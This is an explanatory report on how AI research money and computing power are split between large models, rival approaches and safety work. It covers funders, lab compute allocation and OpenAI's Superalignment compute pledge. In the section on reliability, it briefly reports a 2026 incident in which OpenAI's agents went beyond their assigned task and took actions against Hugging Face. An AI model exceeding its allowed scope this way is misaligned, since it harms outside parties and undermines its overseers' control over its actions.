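# How AI research money and computing power are divided between approaches and safety work

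## What is being allocated, and who decides?

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers try to build computer systems that can do things people use intelligence to do, such as understanding speech or writing software. The work requires money, computing power and skilled people, and there isn't enough of any of them to try every idea. Most of each now goes to training very large neural networks on vast amounts of data, and above all to language models, the kind of network behind chatbots and coding assistants. Smaller amounts go to other ways of building AI and to research on keeping AI systems from causing harm.

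Companies make most of the best-known systems. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), counts 95 notable models from 2025. Industry produced 87, or 91.6%, and academia produced one on its own. The count does not cover every model, only those hand-picked because they advanced the state of the art, drew many citations or had historical importance. It also leaves out most of what universities do, such as finding flaws in companies' models.

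### Money, compute and people

Money is the most flexible of the three inputs because it buys the other two, compute and skilled people. Compute is the processing capacity of specialised chips, measured in arithmetic operations, chip-hours or cost. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, though Google designs its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs). The skilled people are the researchers who develop methods and the engineers who make those methods work on thousands of chips at once.

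Compute has become the scarcest of the three in large-model work. A training run is one continuous use of compute to produce or improve a model, and for a leading model it can last more than 100 days. The research group Epoch AI separates the final training run, which produces the model a company releases, from the many smaller experimental or "derisking" runs that prepare for it. Epoch AI reports that most compute spending at AI labs goes to experiments, partly because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and labs have to try it to find out. Researchers without chips therefore can't find out whether their ideas work.

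Money does not quickly fix this shortage, because a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) explains that labs often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have. A lab that buys too little loses customers to its competitors, and one that buys too much may go bankrupt. Compute is already the largest operating expense of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and its investor prospectus treats a failure to secure enough as a serious risk, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). Even Nvidia, the main seller of AI chips, runs short of them. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads its applied deep learning research, says in Goldman's *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs* (2026) that the chief executive sometimes turns down requests for chips because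 Nvidia has already sold them.

Skilled people are also scarce, but they tend to go where the computing power is. Labs with a lot of compute can pay more and let researchers test ideas at full scale. CNBC reported that many researchers at Google DeepMind were frustrated by their limited access to TPUs, Google's AI chips. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* links this complaint to a run of departures.

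Compute might remain the constraint on AI research even if labour became abundant. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies, who were asked to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee and that each copy thought 30 times faster than a person, multiplying the thinking available by 900. The interviews suggested that compute for experiments would still be the likely bottleneck. Five people is a small sample and the scenario was imaginary, but a mild form of it has since arrived. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) were doing 3.1 workdays of effort in the company's research organisation for every workday of human labour. OpenAI expects that compute may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

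### From hand-written rules to large models

In AI research, a paradigm is a family of methods that a research community builds on. From the 1950s the leading one was symbolic AI, in which programmers wrote facts and rules as explicit symbols and the program reasoned over them by logic or search. It peaked commercially in the 1980s with expert systems, which held thousands of "if this, then that" rules that engineers had drawn from specialists such as doctors. The rules were expensive to write and failed in cases nobody had foreseen. Statistical learning, which gained ground in the 1990s, instead let programs estimate patterns from examples, as a spam filter does when it learns which words mark junk mail. Deep learning, which took off around 2012, uses neural networks, which are many layers of simple numerical units whose connections are adjusted during training. Language models are very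 large neural networks that first learn to predict the next piece of text. Developers then refine them with reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, dates the company's first convincing results with models trained to reason at length to mid-2023.

Older methods such as symbolic techniques still run inside route planners and proof checkers, and many products combine several paradigms. But new resources have shifted towards the large-model paradigm, in which very large neural networks are first trained on vast data and then refined by methods such as reinforcement learning. Some companies chose this paradigm deliberately. Pachocki recalls that OpenAI saw steady returns from larger computers across several projects around 2017. It then sought far more compute than it had planned for and focused its research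 on a few directions that would keep improving with scale.

### Two questions that are easy to confuse

We cannot infer how much money and computing power goes to safety research from how much goes to each paradigm.

Capability research is meant to make models able to do more, and safety research is meant to make them less likely to cause harm. Safety research includes alignment (getting a system to pursue what people intend), evaluation (testing what it can and will do) and interpretability. The split between approaches doesn't determine how much goes to safety. A company could put everything into large models and spend half of it on safety, and a government could support five approaches without spending anything on safety. Some people favour a rival approach on safety grounds, for instance because a person can read a symbolic program line by line, while others favour one because it might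 be cheaper or cleverer. Money for a rival approach counts as safety money only if the work is meant to make systems safer.

Three properties come up whenever people argue about what the dominant approach neglects.

Reliability is how consistently a system behaves as intended, including in unfamiliar conditions. Pachocki gives the example of a 2026 security incident in which OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned task and took actions against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents' good behaviour in training carried over only partly. They did not try to trick people into helping them, but they broke other limits, although their training in other settings had taught values that ruled such actions out.

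Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model and why it gives the outputs it does. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a small network that had learned to add numbers the way hours add on a clock, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. They found that the network turned each number into an angle and added by rotation, a method nobody had programmed into it. Leading language models are vastly larger, and researchers can only partly explain how they work.

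Trustworthiness is the wider set of properties that justify relying on a system: reliability, fairness, privacy, transparency and security. A loan-screening model that gives consistent, mostly accurate answers may be reliable but still not deserve a bank's trust if it rejects creditworthy applicants from one district more often than equally creditworthy ones from elsewhere. Transparency is weak across the industry. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, which makes it harder for outsiders to reproduce results or check safety claims, as Stanford HAI points out.

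Capability and safety research can overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it towards the ones they prefer, began as alignment work and was also key to making early AI assistants useful. Pachocki cites it as evidence that safety and capability usually advance together. The overlap also gives companies some freedom in what they count as "safety spending", so any figure for it calls for caution.

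### What a lab does with its chips

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. It uses its compute in four broad ways. Capability researchers use it for experiments and large training runs. Safety researchers use it for tests such as running a model through thousands of risky situations to see what it does. The lab also uses compute to serve customers through inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests or do work. Finally, the lab's own staff use the models, sometimes heavily. By August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices that outside developers pay.

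The same chips can often do any of these jobs because the arithmetic is similar. A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions with adjustable numbers in it. To answer a request, the chips pass the input through the series once for each piece of text they produce. To train the network, they pass examples through in the same way, then work backwards to calculate how each adjustable number should change. Reinforcement learning combines the two, since the model must produce many attempts at a task before training can reward the better ones. Peter Hoeschele, who runs OpenAI's data-centre team, has even said "Let's stop talking about training versus inference", as quoted in The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*.

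OpenAI has published an unusually direct measurement of how easily chips can be reassigned. On August 7, 2026, it found early signs that its new Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it restricted work on Astra to more secure computing environments. Over the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models in its reinforcement learning work fell by 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had used roughly a quarter of the GPUs and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI interprets the pattern as researchers shifting training and experiments to other models. The data cover only one company for one week, and moving chips between reinforcement learning jobs is about the easiest kind of reassignment. Restricting one kind of capability work freed chips but did not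 by itself move them to safety research.

This flexibility has limits. Large training runs need thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, while a company can spread customer requests over smaller groups. Google's eighth generation of TPUs comes in two versions, one for training and one for inference, as Vahdat explains in *Our eighth generation TPUs*. Several earlier generations handled both jobs on one chip, but the two jobs had come to need increasingly different hardware, according to Quartz (2026). A lab that fills a building with inference chips has decided part of its allocation years in advance. Where the hardware can do both jobs, the lab can change the split by the hour. Anthropic, for example, schedules training around the peak hours of customer demand, Axios reports.

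### Who decides

Leaders at a frontier lab decide how to divide its chips among teams. In Key Context's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman says that every team has people whose productivity depends directly on their compute, and that the company's most intense internal conversations are about who gets it. Research also competes with products for computing power. In a video that Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* describes, Brockman complained that demand for products such as image generation was making it hard to invest in research.

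Google's experience shows how much the allocation procedure matters. At Google Brain, which merged with DeepMind in 2023 to form Google DeepMind, each researcher received credits to spend on chips in an internal market where the price moved with demand. Colleagues pooled their credits and used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026) contrasts this with the present arrangement, in which compute goes mainly to high-priority projects such as Gemini, Google's flagship model, and the research lab competes with the search business and paying cloud customers for TPUs, Google's AI chips. Google says it has a rigorous process for balancing current needs against long-term research. Several critics of the arrangement had left to found their own companies, so they have some interest in making Google sound restrictive,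 but their accounts agree on the main point.

Investors influence research indirectly, by choosing which companies to fund. They seldom specify research topics, but a company's approach is usually clear before they invest. They can also fund an idea that a large lab has passed over. Anna Goldie, who left Google DeepMind to co-found Ricursive Intelligence, raised $335 million and obtained about as much compute as Google had offered her to stay. For founders who can raise that much, the shortage of compute inside a large company is partly a problem of getting permission to use it.

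Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in Anthropic, and they also supply its compute, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists as a risk that they could put their own computing needs first. These investors do not formally control Anthropic. According to the filing, a company owned by the co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, so ordinary shareholders can sell their shares but cannot outvote the founders on those matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects a majority of the board.

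Public agencies mostly award money by competition. At the US National Science Foundation, for example, researchers submit proposals, outside scientists review them, and agency staff use the reviews to choose which to fund. The reviewers come from the same research community as the applicants, so that community's current views on what is promising influence the decision. Philanthropies don't need to make a profit or get a review panel's agreement. Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is a large funder of AI safety research outside the AI companies, and a fairly small staff there can decide to fund a subject that has no market.

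Researchers make the last choice, what to work on, with all the other choices in mind. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023 and is now chief scientist of the interpretability company Goodfire, told The Star that some people at top labs work on language models despite being more interested in other topics, because the work brings compute and promotion and they may otherwise get no chips at all. Andrew Dai, another former Google researcher, noticed in 2025 that Gemini could not tell from a photograph who was winning a board game. He concluded that Google would not spare the compute to work on the problem, and left to start a company that does. Dai said those who stay often pick short-term questions whose answers might go into the next Gemini, because leaders find such requests easier to approve. Approved projects can still be interrupted. In 2024, Google paused some research projects for about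 three months because of a large training run, and some of the researchers gave up on theirs.

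## How much money goes to the main approach, to its rivals and to safety?

Nearly all the money in AI goes to data centres and companies that train large models. Investors have put a few billion dollars into companies that want to build AI some other way, and foundations expect to grant somewhat less than $2 billion for safety work in 2026. Some of these figures are for money that companies have already raised or spent, while others are for money that has only been promised. People also disagree about which work counts as safety research.

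### Large-model companies and their data centres

OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round in March 2025 and closed a $122 billion round a year later, part of it payable in instalments. Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025 and another $30 billion in February 2026. It first sold shares to the public in November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, a record for a flotation.

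Data centres cost even more. By their own accounts, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta together spent a little over $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025. In February 2026, they planned to spend about $650 billion that year. Not all of this is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses and three of the four rent out ordinary computing services. Most of it isn't for research either, because the same data centres are also used to serve customers.

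Adding the investment figures to the data-centre figures would count some money twice. For example, Amazon invests in Anthropic, Anthropic pays Amazon for computing power, and Amazon can then spend that money on more data centres.

### Public research budgets

US federal agencies outside defence budgeted about $3.3 billion for AI research in fiscal 2025, less than 1% of what the four companies spent on buildings and equipment. The National Science Foundation supplies much of the money for AI research at American universities. In 2025 the White House proposed cutting the foundation's budget for all sciences from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion for fiscal 2026. Congress refused and approved about $8.75 billion in January 2026. Even a rejected proposal can do damage, because universities may hesitate to take on doctoral students while they wait for the vote.

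Britain's main public research funder, UKRI, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, its largest single investment area for 2026 to 2030, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. That is about £400 million a year for a wide range of work. UKRI already supports projects including a system that detects faults on the railways and a brain atlas for clinical trials. The same budget also pays for two new laboratories, each with £2 million set aside to hire at least ten doctoral students, according to DSIT's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*.

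Public budgets of this kind group spending by subject or agency, so they don't show how much goes to large models and how much to other approaches. The clearest figures for rival approaches therefore come from private investors.

### What investors pay for alternatives

Four young companies have raised large sums by promising something other than a better chatbot.

AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun founded after leaving Meta, announced about $1.03 billion in funding in March 2026. It builds world models, systems that learn to predict how a situation will change, such as what happens to a cup pushed off a table. World Labs, led by the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li, raised $1 billion in February 2026 for models that generate three-dimensional scenes. David Silver, who led work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo at DeepMind, raised about $1.1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence in April 2026. He wants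 a system to learn from its own experience by trial and reward, without first studying human writing. Unconventional AI, a chip company founded by Naveen Rao, raised $475 million in December 2025 to design hardware that does the work of a neural network using far less energy.

These rounds total about $3.6 billion. Anthropic's IPO alone raised more than 22 times as much. But $3.6 billion is still a lot for four companies with few or no products, and about twice what safety foundations expect to grant in 2026.

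World Labs stays within the large-model paradigm but changes the data from text to images and space. AMI Labs moves further away, because LeCun's method predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of individual words or pixels. LeCun has argued for years that language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence. But his method still trains neural networks on large amounts of recorded data, so AMI Labs is leaving language models more clearly than it is leaving large models.

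Ineffable Intelligence skips the first stage of the dominant approach, training on vast amounts of human data, and relies entirely on reinforcement learning. This is a real difference in method, but it still uses neural networks and will probably need a great deal of compute. Unconventional AI is changing the hardware. If its chips succeed, they could make large neural networks much cheaper to run, which would help the dominant approach as much as any rival.

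Neuro-symbolic systems, which join a neural network to explicit rules and logic, are further from the paradigm, and companies that specialize in them attract much less money. AUI, a New York company that combines a language model with a symbolic reasoning component, raised $20 million in late 2025. Since even AUI uses a language model, a strict count of private money for AI without large neural networks would be tiny compared with the $3.6 billion.

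Foundations pay for some alternatives too. In 2026 Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Wendy Schmidt, invited proposals for hardware fundamentally different from ordinary processors. The awards range from $50,000 to $750,000, according to Granted AI, a grant-listing website. Unconventional AI raised more than 600 times the largest of these awards in its first funding round.

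LawZero belongs in both the safety count and the list of alternatives. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, launched this non-profit in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. It aims to build a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and estimates how likely statements are to be true, but has no goals of its own and takes no actions. The project received one of the first grants from a British alignment fund, according to *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026). LawZero's funding counts as safety money because the design is meant to prevent harm. It is less clear whether it also counts as money for a rival paradigm, because a Scientist AI would still be a neural network trained on a lot of data, though it would learn to do something different.

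### Foundations that pay for safety work

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest outside funder of safety work. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (training people and starting organisations). Coefficient Giving was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

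Even for Coefficient alone, there are three defensible totals for 2025. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest from a grant-making platform, finds $324 million in the public database of Coefficient's main AI fund, or $409 million with a second fund that covers global catastrophic risks more broadly. Coefficient's own figure is $351 million. The gap will be larger for 2026 because the database leaves out some of the biggest grants. These include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, which is Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far.

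A commitment can also cover more than one year of spending. Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to use AI models safely even if the models are working against their users. They also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. A strict definition of safety research would exclude the Epoch AI grant, because Epoch AI's data on AI progress help people make decisions about safety but don't directly make any model safer.

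Other funders are much smaller. The entries in Manifund's bulletin add up to about $570 million from all the listed funders in 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient's share falls from 72% to 54%. The totals include some money twice, as when Coefficient gives to an organisation that then makes grants, and several of the 2026 figures are targets. Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, accounts for $200 million of the 2026 total, but it has since taken down the page that stated that target.

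The money is less widely spread than the list of funders suggests. Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also supplies $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and has backed a newer fund, Lightcone Commons. But Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed over $200 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation in 2025, more than twice the previous year's amount, though this covers all its causes.

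The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, may become the second-largest funder. In June 2026 it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, according to *Resilience in the age of AI* by Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the programme. The Foundation also expects to invest $25 billion in AI resilience and medical research in the years ahead, but hasn't said how it will divide the money. AI resilience covers defence against engineered diseases, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of the models themselves. OpenAI says work on model safety includes independent testing, industry standards and basic research. If the four areas got equal shares, about $33 million of the $130 million would go to model safety. The real share is unknown because the Foundation had not published a list of these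 grants as of November 1, 2026, according to Manifund.

Schmidt Sciences gave $10 million to 27 AI safety projects in 2025, and Manifund expects it to give about twice that in 2026. The 2026 projects may also be larger, judging by Schmidt Sciences' calls for proposals. One offered up to $5 million per project for research on trustworthy AI, and another, described in UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026), offered awards of $300,000 to $1 million for interpretability. Schmidt Sciences had promised decisions on both in the summer but had not announced any winners as of November 1.

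Money may no longer be the main limit on this field. Coefficient says its impact is limited mainly by staff time. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* similarly argues that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars, but very few people can find and vet good projects. According to the post, a new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. The post is a job advertisement, so it has an incentive to overstate the importance of the work. Still, the growth figures are consistent with its argument, since a funder that nearly triples its commitments in a year needs its staff to make many more decisions.

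### Governments and companies as safety funders

Britain has the most visible public programme. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests leading models and studies their risks, has £66 million per financial year. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) adds £120 million ($161 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The same package contains £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for two cybersecurity projects. These two sums are for protecting people from what others might do with AI, and part of the money goes to AI tools for the defenders. Counting the whole package as "AI safety" gives £415 million, about three and a half times the £120 million for the institute.

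The institute also runs the Alignment Project, an international fund that awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. Griffin reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries, so roughly one in thirteen succeeded. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences. Anyone who adds up safety money from companies, foundations and the British government separately can easily count parts of this £27 million twice.

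A second British programme shows how safety research can come to depend on the large-model approach. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started Safeguarded AI to develop AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) puts the programme's budget at £59 million. ARIA planned to have one new organisation develop the machine learning the programme needed. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists that phase at £18 million, almost a third of the total.

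ARIA cancelled it in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. The programme's leader explained in an interview published by ARIA (2025) that the latest frontier models had improved so quickly that many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive "by default". The leader also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the narrower plan in place since May 2026, which is to develop better tools for mathematical proof and use them in cybersecurity. This looks like a sensible use of public money, since ARIA could hardly compete with frontier labs at their own work with £18 million. It also means that a programme meant to give AI a firmer mathematical basis now relies on large models that companies build for other reasons.

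Companies jointly make some outside grants. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 recipients of a little more than $5 million in total. According to Manifund, the fund began in 2023 with over $10 million and now appears to be winding down. Companies almost certainly spend far more on their own safety teams than on grants like these, but they disclose little of that spending in a form that outsiders can compare. This gap affects any estimate of total safety spending more than all the small foundations combined.

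### The money from Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic's flotation created a much larger pool of possible funding, though nobody has yet set most of it aside for safety. The pool has three parts.

The company gave 846.8 million shares, 5% of the total, to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Canelakes values the shares at about $74 billion, based on the November 23, 2026 closing price of $87.64. Each $1 change in the share price changes the fund's value by about $850 million, more than twice what Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2025. Anthropic has announced no timetable for spending the fund's money.

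TechCrunch estimates that employees have pledged shares worth about $23 billion and that the company's matching contributions would add roughly $53 billion, assuming a price of about $95 a share. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some have put shares into donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity but have no annual deadline for paying it out.

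Anthropic's seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares. In October, Sataua (2026) estimated that the pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion, based on the last private share price (*Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). A month later, it was worth $112 billion at the IPO price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The pledge isn't legally binding, and Anthropic describes it as revocable in its own filing.

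None of these promises sets an amount for safety research. Anthropic has recently given $200 million to study and address the effects of AI on jobs, $150 million to place early-career workers at non-profits, and $50 million to charities near San Francisco. It has also given $40 million to a political group that argues for AI safeguards, which is safety policy but not research. Pollard mentions global health and animal welfare groups among those hoping for donations from staff.

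A widely repeated estimate puts the new giving at $37 billion a year. According to TNW, Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, added up the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees, and got about $370 billion. She then assumed that they give away 10% each year. Both the total and the 10% rate could be far off. But if only 1% of the $37 billion went to safety research, it would come to $370 million a year, slightly more than Coefficient's total for 2025.

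Money from this source would also make outside safety work depend on the success of the companies it is supposed to examine. TNW points out that if AI shares fell, the budgets of independent critics would fall too. Researchers may also soften their criticism of a company whose shares pay their salaries. Some funders have taken precautions. Coefficient says it will normally donate any stake it acquires in for-profit AI companies to a malaria charity, so that its policy work has no financial interest in them. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. If many funders adopted Astralis's rule, it would exclude most of the expected windfall.

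### The flows side by side

The table gives the main sums. Adding them would be misleading, because they overlap and because a pledge of shares is worth much less to a researcher than a signed grant. Sterling amounts are converted at about $1.34 to the pound, the rate in the Hürriyet Daily News report.

| Flow | Amount | Date or period | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI funding rounds | $40bn; $122bn | March 2025; March 2026 | Raised, partly in instalments | Company announcements |
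| Anthropic flotation | $81.3bn | November 2026 | Raised | Canelakes |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | Over $400bn; about $650bn | 2025; 2026 | Spent; planned in February | Company accounts and forecasts |
| US non-defence AI research | About $3.3bn | Fiscal 2025 | Budget | Federal budget figures |
| UKRI funding for AI | £1.6bn ($2.1bn) | 2026 to 2030 | Commitment | UK government |
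| AMI Labs, World Labs, Ineffable Intelligence and Unconventional AI | About $3.6bn | December 2025 to April 2026 | Raised | Company announcements |
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | $351m; over $1bn | 2025; 2026 | Committed; expected | Coefficient Giving |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | Over $130m | June 2026 | Grants being finalised | Zaremba |
| Eleven smaller safety funders | About $160m; about $600m | 2025; 2026 | Donated; expected | Manifund |
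| UK AI Security Institute | £66m ($89m) | Each financial year | Budget | UK AI Security Institute |
| Extra money for the institute | £120m ($161m) | October 2026 | Announced | HM Treasury |
| Alignment Project, first round | Over £27m ($36m) | 2025 to 2026 | Awarded | UK AI Security Institute |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59m ($79m) | Whole programme | Budget | University of Oxford |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $74bn | November 23, 2026 | Shares, for many causes | Canelakes |
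| Anthropic founders' pledge | $112bn | November 2026 | Revocable promise | Pollard |

### Why the published ratios disagree

People who argue about AI policy often cite the ratio of spending on making AI more capable to spending on making it safe. Some put it at 100 to 1 and others at 10,000 to 1, and both ratios can describe the same spending.

This example uses invented round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. A hypothetical industry spends $500 billion a year on data centres and $50 billion on research. It spends $50 million on alignment and interpretability research, and another $450 million on training its chatbots to refuse harmful requests and checking that they do.

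| What counts as safety | Compared with research ($50bn) | Compared with data centres ($500bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability only ($50m) | 1,000 to 1 | 10,000 to 1 |
| The same, plus refusal training and checks ($500m) | 100 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |

The ratio can change by a factor of ten depending on how safety is defined, and by another factor of ten depending on which spending it is compared with. Together, these two choices can change the ratio by a factor of a hundred.

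It seems reasonable to count a study of why refusals fail as safety research, and the routine refusal training of each new product as a cost of selling it, though in practice the same people may do both in the same week. Refusal training is meant to prevent harm, and it does make a model less likely to help someone build a weapon. But a company would do much of it anyway, because few businesses will buy a chatbot that embarrasses them, and much of it applies known methods to a new model.

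For showing what researchers work on, research spending is a better comparison for safety spending than data-centre spending is. Data-centre spending buys equipment that lasts for years and mostly serves customers, and safety researchers use some of it themselves. Comparing it with a year of safety grants is like comparing the cost of a factory with one department's annual budget. Capital spending is more useful for showing how much society invests in spreading AI compared with precautions.

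The four companies' capital spending in 2025 was about 700 times the grants in Manifund's list for that year. The same ratio falls to about 350 when calculated from plans and expectations for 2026, because safety grants more than triple while capital spending grows by a little over half. Coefficient accounts for nearly half of the increase in grants. Neither ratio includes government programmes or the labs' own safety teams, so the ratio of capital spending to all safety spending is lower in both years.

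## How do the leading companies divide their compute?

Frontier labs' own safety work is the biggest gap in the funding totals, and much of its cost is compute. A little is known about how OpenAI and Anthropic divide their compute. OpenAI made a public promise about this in 2023 and published a cost estimate in August 2026. Anthropic labelled a week of its research computing by purpose, and its accounts imply an upper limit on how much compute goes to paying customers. These figures are percentages of different totals, so 20% in one can be a very different amount of compute from 20% in another.

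### OpenAI's 2023 pledge

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI pledged in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) to give this problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

OpenAI's promise counted only the compute it had "secured to date" in July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the company's total as it obtained more. The South China Morning Post left out this limit and reported that the project would take a fifth of OpenAI's compute. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

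The wording also left open how OpenAI would spread the compute over the four years. A person familiar with the team said the company never explained this (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The promise could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

The choice between these readings matters. For example, a hypothetical lab has 100 units of compute in the first year, doubles its total every year, and promises 20% of the original 100 units.

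| Year | Lab's total compute | Share for alignment at 20 units a year | Share for alignment at 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| Second | 200 | 10% | 2.5% |
| Third | 400 | 5% | 1.25% |
| Fourth | 800 | 2.5% | About 0.6% |

The lab has 1,500 units over the four years. Alignment gets 80 of them (5.3%) on the generous reading and 20 (1.3%) on the less generous one. A lab that grew this fast could keep its promise in full and still spend very little of its compute on alignment.

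It was also unclear who would get the compute. OpenAI first gave the 20% figure in the same sentence that introduced the new team, which made it sound like the team's budget. Later in the announcement, OpenAI called the team its main bet in basic research but said it expected many teams to contribute.

### What the team received

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never came close to receiving 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

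The sources said OpenAI set each team's compute budget every quarter and gave Superalignment an ordinary budget, with no separate allotment for the pledge. Between budget meetings, teams could ask for extra chips, which the company called "flex" compute. The sources said OpenAI's leaders routinely refused Superalignment's requests. The team did publish some research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the compute shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

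According to these sources, Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win it compute. In November 2023 he voted, as a board member, to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman soon returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five sources said the team's compute problems got worse after that, though another said they had existed from the start. The pledge seems to have depended on the team having a powerful advocate.

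The sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their equity in the company. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Leike said much the same publicly after resigning, writing that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". An April 2026 investigation in The New Yorker put the team's actual share of compute at 1 to 2%.

OpenAI has since described the pledge more broadly. In a 2024 letter to US senators, it referred to "AI safety" in general and wrote that the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" and that it was continuing to uphold it. The original announcement partly supports this reading, since it mentioned contributions from many teams. However, the 2023 pledge was for aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI described its safety work on existing products such as ChatGPT as additional to that. The 20%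 is much easier to reach if work on existing products counts.

The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could have provided very little of the compute in the first three years without strictly breaking the promise. To check whether OpenAI keeps it, an outsider would need to know how much compute the company had secured in July 2023 and which work it has counted since. The team very likely got far less than its members expected, but it is still unknown whether OpenAI will fulfil the promise to the letter.

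Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to Leike's criticism by describing a different approach to safety, with much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make later, more powerful models safe. A company can therefore move resources away from one kind of safety research without spending less on safety overall, and a single percentage for "safety" would not show the change.

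### The pause of August 2026

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped some capability work for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the pause covered reinforcement learning on the newest models the company meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold after the two weeks, while the company ran smaller training jobs and tested its safeguards.

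OpenAI's two-week pause in AI training was the first time it had stopped any AI development over safety concerns, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Other research and work on customer products continued. Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones.

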